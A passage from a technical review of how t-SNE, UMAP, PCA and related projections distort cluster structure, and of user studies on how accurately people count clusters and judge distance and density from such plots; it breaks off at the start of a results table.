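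The same data can also produce different plots, because the program makes random choices. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, measured this variation for UMAP on 31 data sets. They ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each data set at the default settings, then aligned the plots so that rotation and size didn't count as differences. The amount of variation depended heavily on the data set. For one made of circles in three dimensions, even the number of apparent clusters changed between runs. Two analysts using the same data and settings could therefore report different cluster counts, even if both counted perfectly.

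Structure that stays the same across repeated runs of a projection program can still be false. Nylund and colleagues tested UMAP on a single Gaussian cloud in three dimensions, which has no clusters. UMAP drew almost the same picture every time, with dense and sparse areas that the underlying distribution doesn't have, and the median of 1,000 runs looked almost identical to a single run. The false structure persisted because every run used the same sample and reproduced its chance irregularities.

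A better check is to change the data slightly between runs. Nylund and colleagues added random noise or left out some of the points, then took each point's median position across runs. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the spurious pattern without much effect on standard quality measures. Larger amounts preserved local neighbourhoods less well but often improved measures of the overall layout. Nobody has tested whether readers of these median plots make fewer mistakes.

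### One added point and hidden outliers

A single extra point can also erase the clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear groups. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the groups disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot barely changed.

In a round cloud of points with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions, two random points are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre. A point at the centre is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. Much of the probability that would otherwise link members of the same cluster goes to that central point instead, especially at low perplexity.

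Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE with a perplexity of 1 can fail to distinguish clustered data from unclustered data. They construct one data set whose silhouette score is 0 for every grouping and another that scores 0.42 for the right grouping. After they add a central point to each, t-SNE has the same loss for both, so no t-SNE plot can distinguish them. A perplexity of 1 is far below the usual range, but their simulations show similar damage at ordinary settings. UMAP was less sensitive to a single central point, though several such points could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

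An ordinary sample rarely contains such a point, because its points all lie far from the centre. But an analyst who adds the average of the data as a reference mark could create the problem by accident.

*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* shows how to locate this kind of failure by separating the step that works out which points are neighbours from the step that places them on the plane. It measures the first step with two scores, which require labels for the expected clusters. For each point, precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to points with the same label, and recall is the share of points with the same label that it has any link to. If these scores are low, the neighbour links do not capture the expected clusters, and no placement of the points can recover them. If they are high and the plot still shows no groups, the problem is in the placement. The problems caused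 by a central point arise in the first step, while differences between runs on the same data mostly arise in the second.

t-SNE pulls outliers in toward the rest of the data. Bergam and colleagues measure how far out a point is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by roughly the diameter of those other points. This ratio has no upper limit in the original data. They prove that in a finished t-SNE plot with many points it can't be much more than 3.27, and in their experiments it rarely exceeded 0.2. This happens because each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, however remote the point is. An outlier is therefore as strongly attached to its nearest points as any other point is, so the plot places it near them.

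In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP also hid outliers and tended to put them inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often put them at the edges. If the data has many extreme outliers, though, they can dominate a PCA plot and obscure the clusters.

### What PCA hides and what it draws

PCA can hide a gap in the data but can't create one. Suppose the data vary in three directions. They form no groups along the first two, which have variances of 100 and 64. Along the third, half the points lie around +3 and half around −3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. The centres are 6 units apart, or 12 standard deviations, so a histogram along this direction would show two peaks with nothing between them.

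The variance along the third direction is 3² + 0.5² = 9.25. PCA ranks directions by variance alone, so it keeps the two background directions and drops the third. The plot shows a single blob, even though it retains 164/173.25, or about 95%, of the variance. A plot can therefore retain a high percentage of the variance and still hide the clusters.

Neighbour-based methods such as t-SNE and UMAP have a better chance of separating the two groups in these data. With 1,000 points, there is about one point from each group per unit of area near the middle of the background. A point's 15 nearest neighbours there lie within about 2 or 3 units, while the other group is about 6 units away. Nearly all of the point's links are therefore to its own group, and the methods can use those links to separate the two.

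Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy, robustness and scalability of dimensionality reduction methods for single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, measured how much cluster structure these methods lose on single-cell data. They ran a clustering algorithm on the reduced data and compared its groups with known cell types. Their score, normalised mutual information (NMI), is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. PCA averaged 0.68 with the fewest components they tried and 0.83 with the most, so the later components carried information about the clusters. The fewest components were often more than two, because the number depended on the size of the data set, so a two-dimensional PCA plot could score lower than 0.68. t-SNE, run with only two components, also averaged 0.68.

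PCA can also produce a striking shape from data with no structure. A random walk is a series of positions, each equal to the last plus a random step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyzes a long random walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps. At step t of n, the position along the k-th PCA direction is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and that direction accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

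The first two principal components of a high-dimensional random walk hold about 61% and 15% of the variance. If the position along the first is x = cos θ, the position along the second is proportional to cos 2θ = 2x² − 1, so the plot is a parabola. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves closely matched the formula. The walk has no preferred direction and no built-in reversal, but the plot shows a smooth arc that readers could mistake for a process with a beginning, a turning point and an end.

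The arc can also look like two clusters, because the cosine changes slowly near its extremes and points bunch up at both ends. About 41% of the points fall in the leftmost and rightmost tenths of the plot's width. There is no gap between the ends, but a reader who goes by density might still count two groups.

This applies to data in which each point is a small step from the one before, such as the weights of a neural network saved during training, but not to an unordered set of independent points. t-SNE and UMAP can also suggest trajectories that don't exist, according to *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*.

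### Counting clusters before and after projection

*Haematology dimension reduction, a large scale application to regular care haematology data* (Joosse, Chumsaeng-Reijers and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of clusters in the same data before and after projection. The comparison used a random sample of 100,000 from more than 3 million routine blood tests, each with 70 measurements. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions and can leave stray points unassigned, found 12 clusters in the original data. The table shows what it found after each method reduced the data to 3, 6 or 12 dimensions. TriMap and PaCMAP are related to UMAP, and the random projection was a control.

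| Method | 3 dimensions | 6 dimensions | 12 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 32 | 31 | 12 |
| UMAP | 115 | 84 | 81 |
| TriMap | 45 | 44 | 53 |
| PaCMAP | 42 | 43 | 54 |
| Random projection | 30 | 22 | 5 |

The cluster count rose seven- to tenfold after UMAP, but UMAP may not have caused all of the increase. A random projection is linear, so it can't create gaps, yet HDBSCAN found 30 clusters after one reduced the data to three dimensions. Some of the extra clusters probably appear because HDBSCAN finds dense regions more easily in fewer dimensions. Based on this control, that effect could account for about 30 clusters in three dimensions, which leaves a large excess attributable to UMAP.

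It is also unclear whether 12 was the right number of clusters. Joosse and colleagues had no reliable diagnoses to use as labels, and HDBSCAN may have missed real groups in the full 70 dimensions. None of the reductions was to two dimensions, so the study doesn't show how many clusters would appear in a 2D plot.

The low overlap between the clusters before and after projection is more troubling than the counts. No method had an NMI above 0.12. PCA with 12 dimensions gave 12 clusters, the same number as in the original data, but its NMI was 0.07, so a reader who compared only the counts would miss that the clusters were almost entirely different.

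### Right cluster, wrong neighbours

A better method might avoid some of these faults, but *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) examines limits that apply to every method. The paper represents the data as a graph that links each point to its neighbours. A plot preserves the graph if, for some distance r, all linked points are closer than r and all unlinked points are at least r apart. A looser definition lets unlinked points be as close as αr, where α is below 1. Both definitions allow any distortion of distances that meets these conditions.

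Even this is usually impossible in two dimensions. Snoeck and colleagues prove that, for all but a tiny fraction of graphs with n points, preserving the graph in ordinary Euclidean space requires at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, which is more than 660 for 10,000 points.

But "almost all graphs" is a poor description of real data. In a typical graph, each point is linked to about half of the others, whereas UMAP uses 15 neighbours per point by default. For graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, the proven minimum grows only slightly more slowly than log n. With 10,000 points, 15 neighbours each and α = 1, the formula gives about 1.6 dimensions, so it doesn't rule out a two-dimensional plot. The theorem shows that two dimensions must eventually fail for typical graphs with a fixed number of neighbours per point as the number of points grows, but not that a particular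 plot of 10,000 points has failed.

Their result for clustered data helps to explain what goes wrong in practice. Suppose two points in the same cluster are neighbours with probability p, and two points in different clusters with a lower probability q. With k clusters of roughly equal size, the number of dimensions needed is at least about

((1 − ξ) log n + ξ log(k/2)) / log(8/α), where ξ = p − q + pq

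If all points within a cluster are neighbours (p = 1), then ξ = 1 and this minimum depends only on the number of clusters. Otherwise the minimum grows with the number of points, even when the clusters are distinct. Showing which cluster a point belongs to is therefore easier than showing which members of the cluster are closest to it. Snoeck and colleagues use this difference to reconcile their result with the guarantee for t-SNE, which concerns only whole clusters.

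Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest neighbours in t-SNE and UMAP plots. The average Jaccard distance between the two lists, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. This corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. Some of the loss came from first reducing the data to a few dozen dimensions with PCA, as is usual, but skipping that step did not reduce the loss and often increased it.

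Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, similarly found that no method kept more than 40% of cells' ten nearest neighbours. But t-SNE and UMAP still placed most cells near others of the same type. In those plots, a cell's neighbours predicted its type correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for PCA.

### Whether the plots are useful

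These two teams largely agree on the measurements but draw opposite conclusions. Chari and Pachter consider t-SNE and UMAP plots counterproductive even for exploring data. To make the point, they trained a neural network, Picasso, to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, or better.

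Lause and colleagues reproduced these scores but argued that they measure the wrong thing. Both scores depend on distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve, and biologists mostly want to see groups of similar cells. On four other measures, including how accurately a cell's type can be predicted from its neighbours, t-SNE and UMAP beat both the elephant and PCA by wide margins. This convincingly answers the claim that the plots are as arbitrary as the elephant.

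The evidence from Lause and colleagues is less convincing on whether t-SNE and UMAP create false clusters. The cell types in the real data came from clustering algorithms, so the test might have favoured methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated it on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion. But this only shows that t-SNE and UMAP can separate clusters that exist, because none of the tests used data without clusters. Predicting a cell's type from its neighbours also wouldn't penalise a plot that split one type into several separate groups, since each group would still contain a single type.

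Lause and colleagues also found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores in the plots than in the full data. They suggest that distances in thousands of dimensions are so noisy that it may be better not to preserve them. The theorem about adding a constant also allows a less favourable reading, in which the plot exaggerates a weak separation. If most of the constant that the projection removes is measurement noise, the plot reveals the clusters, but if the constant reflects real differences between individual cells, the plot makes the types look more distinct than they are. The plot looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the original data.

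Chari and Pachter's best evidence concerns the plots biologists often use to check whether cells from two merged experiments have mixed. Cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus were well mixed in the full data but looked more separate in the UMAP plot. When the same data were scaled another way, many cells were completely unmixed in the full data, but the plot showed them as well mixed. In a third case, two merging methods produced similar mixing in the full data, but one looked successful and the other looked like a failure in the plots, so someone choosing between them by eye would have relied on a difference that was mostly an effect of the projection.

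Lause and colleagues replied only to the elephant argument and didn't address these cases. They agree that the plots distort distances and that nobody should use the plots for further calculations. They recommend using them to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test on the high-dimensional data by other means.

De Bodt and colleagues take the same side. The group of 21 includes Kobak, who co-wrote the reply, and McInnes, who co-created UMAP. They report that plots led them to unexpected findings in their own work, such as clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and that plots can expose duplicated samples and wrong labels. They also point out that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, though they also require subjective choices and arguably distort the data more by forcing every point into a category.

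Their examples support a limited use of the plots. Anyone can check whether the papers in a suspicious cluster were retracted, or whether two samples are duplicates, without relying on the plot. Claims about how many clusters there are, how far apart they lie or how well two groups mix are harder to check independently, and they are also the claims that projection makes least reliable.

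## Estimating the number of clusters in high-dimensional data

When people count clusters in a projection, their own errors add to those the projection introduces. Some researchers have measured the combined error by comparing people's counts with what is known about the original data, usually the number of class labels.

Ventocilla and Riveiro (2020), in *A comparative user study of visualization techniques for cluster analysis*, asked people to estimate k for six data sets, using eight kinds of display. These included t-SNE plots, dendrograms and some less common types:

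- Star Coordinates give each variable an arrow from a common centre. An item's position is the sum of its arrows, each scaled by the item's value.
- Radial Visualizations put the variables around a circle and pull each item towards those on which it has high values.
- U-Matrices fit a grid of typical items to the data and shade it by the distance between neighbouring cells, so clusters look like patches with contrasting borders.
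- Reachability plots are bar charts in which each bar shows how far the next point lies from those already visited. Clusters look like valleys.

Estimates from t-SNE plots tended to be closest to the number of labels. Estimates from dendrograms tended to differ from those from the other displays. Estimates from Star Coordinates and Radial Visualizations were similar to each other, probably because both methods pull points towards the variables. People rated U-Matrices and reachability plots low for usability.

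The paper's abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so "closest" could mean off by one cluster or by several. It also leaves out the number of participants, the names of the data sets and two of the eight techniques.

### Reading k from a dendrogram

People may get a different number of clusters from a dendrogram than from a scatterplot, because in a dendrogram they have to choose a height, whereas in a scatterplot they look for separate groups. To find the number of clusters, k, a reader draws a horizontal line across the tree at the chosen height and counts the branches it crosses. For example, under single linkage, five points on a line at 0, 1, 4, 5.2 and 12.2 merge at heights 1, 1.2, 3 and 7. A cut at height 5 gives two clusters, {0, 1, 4, 5.2} and {12.2}, while a cut at height 2 gives three, {0, 1}, {4, 5.2} and {12.2}. In general, k is the number of points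 minus the number of merges below the cut.

A common rule is to cut the tree within the longest range of heights that has no merge. Here that range is 3 to 7, which gives two clusters, one of them a single point. A reader who compares ratios instead would cut between 1.2 and 3, a factor of 2.5, rather than between 3 and 7, a factor of 2.3, and would get three clusters.

The tree also depends on the merging rule. Complete linkage measures the distance between two groups by their farthest members, so the two pairs merge at 5.2 instead of 3, and a cut at 5 gives three clusters instead of two. The rule can also change which points are grouped together. If the last point moves from 12.2 to 8.7, single linkage still joins the two pairs first and leaves that point in its own cluster. Complete linkage joins it to {4, 5.2}, so the final two clusters are {0, 1} and {4, 5.2, 8.7}.

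Ventocilla and Riveiro used Ward's method, which always chooses the merge that adds least to the total squared distance between points and the centres of their clusters. Merging large groups adds a lot to this total, so the last joins can be very tall even when the data have no gaps. For example, if eight points lie in a row, each one unit from the next, single linkage joins them all at height 1 and shows no clusters. If Ward's method pairs them off from one end, it adds 0.5 for each pair, 4 for each group of four and 32 for the final merge. A reader who cuts the dendrogram across the longest vertical stretch without a merge would count two clusters, even though the points are evenly spaced. Part of the difference Ventocilla and Riveiro found may therefore come from Ward's method, although their abstract doesn't say whether the dendrogram estimates were higher or lower than the others.

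Hierarchical clustering and a projection can also group the same points differently. *pandemonium* (2026), which presents software for viewing data in several linked displays, shows a UMAP plot coloured by hierarchical cluster. One group in the UMAP plot contained three of these clusters. In a series of linear projections, the points in that group were widely scattered, with no gaps between the three clusters, so neither grouping matched an obvious gap in the data.

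Alcaide and Aerts (2018), in *MCLEAN*, showed six data science researchers a single-linkage dendrogram of 600 artificial time series of six types. Five of the researchers found between three and five patterns. They may not have missed any clusters, because the distance measure stretched the series in time to align them. This put steadily rising series close to those that jumped to a higher level, and steadily falling series close to those that dropped to a lower one, so four groups is also a defensible answer.

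Two of the researchers made a clearer mistake by counting one loose collection of series as two clusters because its branches were in different parts of the drawing. Left-to-right position means little in a dendrogram, since flipping the branches at any join leaves the tree the same.

Alcaide and Aerts also tested their own display, a simplified tree that records merges only at regular steps in distance. Five of the six researchers found four patterns with steps of 5, and three of those five found six patterns with steps of 20. Six is also the number of types, but the match was probably luck, because the coarser tree contains less information.

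### Counts from five projections

Etemadpour, Motta and colleagues (2014), in *Perception-based Evaluation of Projection Methods for Multidimensional Data Visualization*, had 31 students count clusters in 20 single-colour plots, each visible for up to 30 seconds. The data were two collections of documents and two of images. The researchers projected each collection with five methods, which did not include t-SNE:

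- PCA.
- Isomap, which preserves distances measured along chains of neighbours.
- LSP, which positions a sample of the points and then places the rest close to their neighbours.
- Glimmer, which uses simulated springs to preserve all the distances.
- A tree layout from which the researchers had removed the branches, leaving only the dots.

The researchers took the number of labels as the right answer and divided each student's error by that number, though they acknowledged that this choice of right answer is arguable. Isomap and LSP had the smallest errors, with no significant difference between them. PCA had the next smallest, and Glimmer and the tree layout had the largest. Students most often saw a single cluster in Glimmer plots and rarely saw more than three in PCA plots. With LSP, most students gave the right answer, four, for both document collections.

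The tree layout did best on the images and significantly worse than every other method on the documents. Etemadpour and colleagues suggest that the clusters in the images fitted the tree's structure better. A simpler explanation is that students saw many clusters in the tree layout, and the image collection had ten labels while each document collection had four. A student who always answered 12 would have a relative error of 0.2 with ten labels and 2 with four. A method that makes people see many clusters can seem accurate when the data has many labels.

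The error formula also keeps the error for any undercount below 1, but sets no limit for overcounts. With four labels, for example, an answer of 1 has an error of 0.75. Glimmer may therefore show groups less well than its average error suggests.

The students had little experience with projections, but that may not have mattered much. Ventocilla and Riveiro compared experienced and novice users and found no statistically significant difference between their answers. A small experiment could miss a real difference, but the result suggests that knowing how t-SNE works isn't enough for an analyst to count clusters reliably.

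### Counts as the number of clusters grows

The four collections in that experiment don't show how errors change as k rises, but simulated recordings of brain cells give some idea. An electrode picks up brief electrical pulses, or spikes, from several neurons at once, and researchers group the spikes by shape to work out which came from the same neuron. In *Cluster tendency assessment in neuronal spike data*, Mahallati, Bezdek and colleagues (2019) used simulated recordings with between 3 and 21 sources, in which each spike was a point with 48 coordinates. Because they read the plots themselves, usually with the sources coloured, their estimates of k don't test how well independent readers would do.

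They compared five two-dimensional plots with iVAT, which makes a picture from the distances in the full space. iVAT links all the points into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then replaces the distance between any two points with the length of the longest link on the path between them. This is the height at which the two points join in a single-linkage dendrogram. In the five-point example, the iVAT distance between 0 and 5.2 is 3. iVAT then reorders the points so that clusters look like dark squares along the diagonal of a grid, and the reader counts the squares.

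The table shows the counts that Mahallati and colleagues report for six of their mixtures.

| Sources in the mixture | Count from t-SNE | Count from iVAT |
|---|---|---|
| 3, poorly separated | 2 without colours | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10, a different mixture | 5 | 2 |
| 15 | 13 with colours, 9 or 10 without | 9 |
| 20 | 12 | 13 |

Mahallati and colleagues conclude that t-SNE and iVAT usually give useful estimates up to about 15 clusters, and that the other plots, including PCA, almost always fail with four or more. The comparison between methods is convincing, but the limit of 15 seems high. Without colours, which an analyst with a real recording wouldn't have, the count from the 15-source plot was too low by a third or more. The two mixtures of ten show that the number of sources alone doesn't determine the error. In the second, iVAT separated one source with an unusual waveform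 but showed the other nine as one block.

Mahallati and colleagues repeated the comparison on real spikes from nine neurons of the same type in rat brains. For one mixture of three neurons, they saw one cluster in two of the plots, two clusters each in the plots from PCA and Sammon mapping (an older method that tries to preserve distances), and three in the t-SNE plot. For a mixture of four, they thought t-SNE arguably showed all four, but conceded that four clusters could not be distinguished without colours.

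They also tested the projection without human readers by running k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a given number of compact groups, and giving it the correct number. On average, its groups matched the neurons slightly better when it used the t-SNE coordinates than when it used the original data. So on these data, t-SNE showed the right number of groups, and those groups corresponded to real neurons. This doesn't help an analyst who still has to find the number of groups.

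### Readers and automatic estimates

An analyst can also let a program choose k. The program usually divides the data into two clusters, then three and so on, scores each result and keeps the best. In the original five-point example, the silhouette score is 0.53 for two clusters and 0.58 for three (a point alone in its cluster counts as 0). The program would therefore choose three, whereas a reader who cut the dendrogram at its longest stretch would choose two.

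The gap statistic, another common choice, compares how tightly the points are grouped at each k with how tightly random points without clusters would be. Such scores are useful for choosing k, but *DRtool* (2025) points out that they give no information about the individual clusters. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) compared 26 such scores on 16,177 data sets. With so many scores available, there is no single automatic estimate of the number of clusters, just as there is no single human one.

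Ventocilla and Riveiro found that automatic quality measures tended to give different values of k than people did when they used t-SNE plots or dendrograms. As the number of dimensions rose, the measures tended to differ from people's estimates whichever display people used. A likely reason is that distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so silhouette scores stay close to 0 for every k and small differences determine which k is chosen. But the study used only six data sets, so dimensionality may have varied along with other properties, such as the number of labels or how much the classes overlapped.

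The disagreement doesn't show that the readers were right, because automatic measures have biases of their own. Mahallati and colleagues describe one in Dunn's index, which divides the smallest distance between any two clusters by the largest distance within any cluster. When they applied it to the true grouping, it fell almost steadily as they added neurons. This is partly a result of the formula, since having more clusters creates more chances for two to be close together and for one to be wide. They warn that choosing k by the best score may therefore work badly, and recommend combining several measures. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared mixtures with different numbers of neurons, while an analyst would compare different values of k on the same data.

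### Whether labels are the right answer

The finding that t-SNE gives the most accurate counts depends on class labels matching clusters, which they don't always do. In *Classes are not Clusters*, Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023) list experiments with readers among the work that relies on this match. If two classes overlap in the data, a plot that pulls them apart scores better than a faithful one. In a preliminary experiment, they confirmed that the usual label-based scoring favours the methods that separate such classes most.

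t-SNE could therefore have come closest to the labels either by showing clusters that PCA and other methods hide or by exaggerating weak ones. The neural recordings show that the first can happen, and the theorem about adding a constant to every distance shows that the second can too. Without knowing how well the classes separated in the original data, we can't tell how much each contributed to Ventocilla and Riveiro's result.

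Using only data sets with well-separated classes would make the labels a fair standard, but it would also favour t-SNE, because mathematicians have proved that t-SNE works when clusters are compact and distinct. Labelled data sets also normally have at least two classes, so an experiment that uses only labelled data can't penalise a method for showing clusters where there are none. A projection that split every data set into several groups might score quite well.

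Etemadpour and colleagues' labels may not have been a fair standard either. For the two document collections, the labels had a higher silhouette score in most of the projections than in the original data, so students may have answered correctly partly because the projections exaggerated the separation between classes. In a second task, students counted the groups within a single class. The researchers ran three clustering algorithms to find the right answer, but the algorithms agreed on the number for only one of the four data sets, so the researchers dropped the other three. This disagreement makes it doubtful that each class is one cluster.

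Jeon, Kuo and colleagues propose comparing the plot with the data instead of assuming that classes should separate. They score the separation of each pair of classes from 0 to 1, first in the original data and then in the plot. Label-Trustworthiness falls when classes are less separate in the plot than in the data, and Label-Continuity falls when they are more separate. With two classes that score 0.3 in the data and 0.9 in the plot, Label-Trustworthiness is 1 but Label-Continuity is 0.4. These measures would show whether the t-SNE plots of Ventocilla and Riveiro's data sets exaggerated the separation between classes. *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets* (Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures of how well labels match clusters in different data sets, which experimenters could use to check their data before recruiting participants.

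Planted clusters avoid the problem with labels. *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction* describes an experiment in which 127 people made 1,905 judgments of data with three planted clusters in four dimensions. People saw a projection next to an animation of linear projections and said whether both showed the same data, which they did in every trial analysed.

The odds of a correct answer roughly tripled for UMAP from the least to the most separated data, but fell by a factor of about 14 for t-SNE. In one example with three widely separated clusters, t-SNE split one of them, so a reader who correctly counted the four groups in its plot would have been wrong about the data. But participants did not have to give a number, and they may also have answered "different" because t-SNE had changed the clusters' shapes or the distances between them.

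## Reading membership, distance, density and shape

A reader can count the right number of groups in a projection and still assign points to the wrong groups. Analysts also use plots to judge which groups are close together, how tightly packed a group is and what shape it has. Three experiments tested such readings. t-SNE ranked near the top in one and at the bottom in another, and the third gave mixed results.

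### Four tasks with a lasso

In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues had 60 people, nearly all of them graduate students, draw loops around dots with an on-screen lasso. The plots showed eight data sets, each projected with 12 methods, and everyone did four tasks on all 96 plots:

1. Outline every well-separated cluster.
2. Outline the cluster that contains a given dot.
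3. Outline the cluster nearest to a given cluster.
4. Outline the densest cluster.

The given dot or cluster was red and everything else was grey, so nobody saw the full set of class labels. The data sets had 151 to 1,083 items and three to eight classes. They included photographs of five people, handwritten digits and measurements of olive oils. For the second task, the researchers chose a hard dot in each data set, the one with the lowest silhouette score in the original data.

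The 12 methods included PCA, t-SNE, UMAP, Isomap and linear versions of methods that keep neighbours together. One of the linear versions, t-SNLE, has the same aim as t-SNE but can only choose the plane onto which it projects the data.

### Scoring an outline

Xia and colleagues scored each outline against the class labels, which they treated as the right answer. They measured precision, the share of the outlined dots that belong to the right class, and recall, the share of that class's dots that are inside the outline.

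Suppose class A has 60 dots and class B has 40, and the task is to outline the cluster that contains a given dot from class A. If the projection merges the two classes into one blob, a reader will outline all 100 dots, which lowers precision to 60% but leaves recall at 100%. If it splits class A into separate groups of 40 and 20, a reader who outlines the larger group will still have a precision of 100%, but the missing 20 dots lower recall to 67%.

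In the first task the reader draws several outlines, so the researchers had to decide which class each one stood for. They matched each outline with the class that contributed most of its dots. If two outlines matched the same class, only the one with more dots from that class counted. The scores are then

precision = Σ |Cᵢ ∩ f(Cᵢ)| / Σ |Cᵢ|

recall = Σ |Cᵢ ∩ f(Cᵢ)| / Σ |Gⱼ|

where Cᵢ is an outline, f(Cᵢ) is its matching class (or nothing, if another outline took that class), Gⱼ is a class, and the bars mean the number of dots.

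By these formulas, merging and splitting each lower both scores, although Xia and colleagues attribute lower precision to merging and lower recall to splitting. If a reader outlines classes A and B together, 60 of the 100 dots count, and both scores are 60%. If a reader outlines class B correctly and class A in two pieces, 40 + 40 = 80 dots count, and both scores are 80%. The scores are always equal when the reader outlines every dot exactly once, so in the first task they are close to being a single measurement and can't show whether a projection merged clusters or split them.

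### Good outlines, poor distances

The table shows the average scores over all 12 methods, with the method that had the highest precision.

| Task | Average precision | Average recall | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline every cluster | 69% | 67% | 89% (UMAP) |
| Find a dot's cluster | 67% | 74% | 86% (UMAP) |
| Find the nearest cluster | 32% | 60% | 44% (UMAP) |
| Find the densest cluster | 29% | 46% | 41% (t-SNLE) |

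In the first task, precision and recall were both about 89% for UMAP and 85% for t-SNE, significantly better than for any other method. These two also had the highest precision in the second task, where people needed only about four seconds per plot. Keeping neighbours together also helped among the linear methods, where t-SNLE beat PCA at outlining. But LLE, an older nonlinear method that also aims to keep neighbours together, did worse than Isomap and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to preserve all the distances.

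Readings of distance and density were much worse. People averaged 32% precision when asked for the nearest cluster and 29% when asked for the densest. With the numbers of classes in these eight data sets, a reader who outlined clusters perfectly but picked one at random would average about 28% and 21%. People's outlines were far from perfect, so they would have scored even lower by guessing. They must therefore have got some information about distance and density from the plots, but not much.

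Linear methods did relatively well on these two tasks. For the nearest cluster, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) had a recall of 75% and PCA had 74%, compared with 54% for UMAP. But their precision was no higher than UMAP's, at 44% for NMF and 39% for PCA. Merged clusters produce high recall with low precision, because a loop around a large blob often takes in the right cluster along with others. The linear methods' advantage in judging distance may therefore be smaller than their recall suggests.

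The evidence on density is more convincing. t-SNLE had the highest precision, and NPE, another linear method that keeps neighbours together, had the highest recall, at 63%. t-SNE and UMAP did significantly worse than MDS and Isomap on both measures. This is unsurprising for t-SNE, which tends to even out differences in density. PCA was not the best method for either distance or density, although Xia and colleagues had expected it to be the best for both.

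Some of the wrong answers about distance may have come from how the researchers defined distance rather than from the projection. They defined the distance between two classes as the average over all pairs of points, one from each class. This average grows when a class is more spread out, even if its edge stays where it is. In Etemadpour and colleagues' study, students tended to call a sparse cluster closer than a dense one when the nearest edges were equally far away. By average distance they would have been wrong, although they were looking at simple 2D plots with no projection error.

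Everyone also did the tasks in the same order and on the same plots. The red cluster in the third task showed people one complete class, which could have helped them in the fourth. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

### Easy data and informed settings

Two choices in the design probably raised the scores, especially those of t-SNE and UMAP.

Xia and colleagues picked their eight data sets from 41 candidates, keeping only those whose classes were visibly separate in at least one projection. This makes sense for comparing methods, since nobody can outline classes that overlap everywhere. But it means the 89% score comes from data already known to have visible clusters, while an analyst with new data doesn't know whether it has any.

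This selection probably favoured data on which t-SNE and UMAP work. The researchers measured separation with two scores built on graphs of neighbouring points, and both methods are designed to keep neighbours together, so they probably supplied many of the clear projections. The researchers argue that the selection introduced little bias between methods because any of the 12 could supply the clear projection, but the test would be fair only if all 12 had an equal chance of doing so.

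The other choice was how to set the neighbourhood size, which is adjustable in eight of the 12 methods, including t-SNE and UMAP. Before the main experiment, 20 other students looked at plots made with five different values and voted for the one that best showed the structure of the data. They had been told the number and sizes of the classes. The main experiment used the value with the most votes for each data set. PCA has no such setting, so it could not benefit from this tuning.

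For t-SNE, the students settled on a perplexity of 5 for three data sets, 15 for two and 40 for three. They never settled on 30, a common default, although it was one of the options. An analyst who doesn't know the classes can't choose a setting this way, and would probably have got less accurate plots from at least some of these data sets. The experiment didn't measure this difference, because nobody outlined clusters in plots made with default settings.

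### Comparing a plot with a tour

Lakshika's (2026) doctoral thesis, *New Interactive Visual Tools and Statistical Methodology*, reports an experiment in which 127 people judged whether a projection and an animation showed the same data. The experiment used default settings.

The animation was a tour, which moves smoothly from one linear projection to the next so that the viewer sees the data from a gradually changing angle (Lee, Laa and Cook, 2020, *Casting Multiple Shadows*). As with PCA, a frame can show a gap only if the gap exists in the data, but clusters that overlap from one angle may appear separate from another.

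A user study in another thesis, *Interactive and dynamic visualization of high-dimensional data* (2023), provides some evidence that people can use tours well. A tour that people could steer by hand worked better than traditional displays for attributing structure to particular variables, though that is a different task from recognising clusters.

Lakshika generated data in four dimensions, few enough that a tour is easy to follow. Each data set had three clusters of different sizes and shapes, such as a spiral, a pyramid and a hemisphere. Two clusters were close together and the third was farther away. Lakshika varied the distances between the cluster centres over five levels, from strong overlap to clear separation, and projected the data with t-SNE, UMAP and three other methods. Each person judged 20 pairs of displays, and the analysis covers only the 15 pairs in which both displays showed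 the same data.

To measure the effect of separation, Lakshika fitted this model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = μ + βd + γ

P is the probability that a person correctly answers "same", and d is the separation of the clusters. The values of μ and β differ between methods, and γ allows for some people answering "same" more often than others. The main measure of separation is the distance of the cluster centres from the centre of the data, divided by the distance of the points from their own cluster's centre. Lakshika rescaled it so that the least separated data had d = 0 and the most separated had d = 1. The slope β is therefore the change in log-odds over the whole range.

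| Method | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
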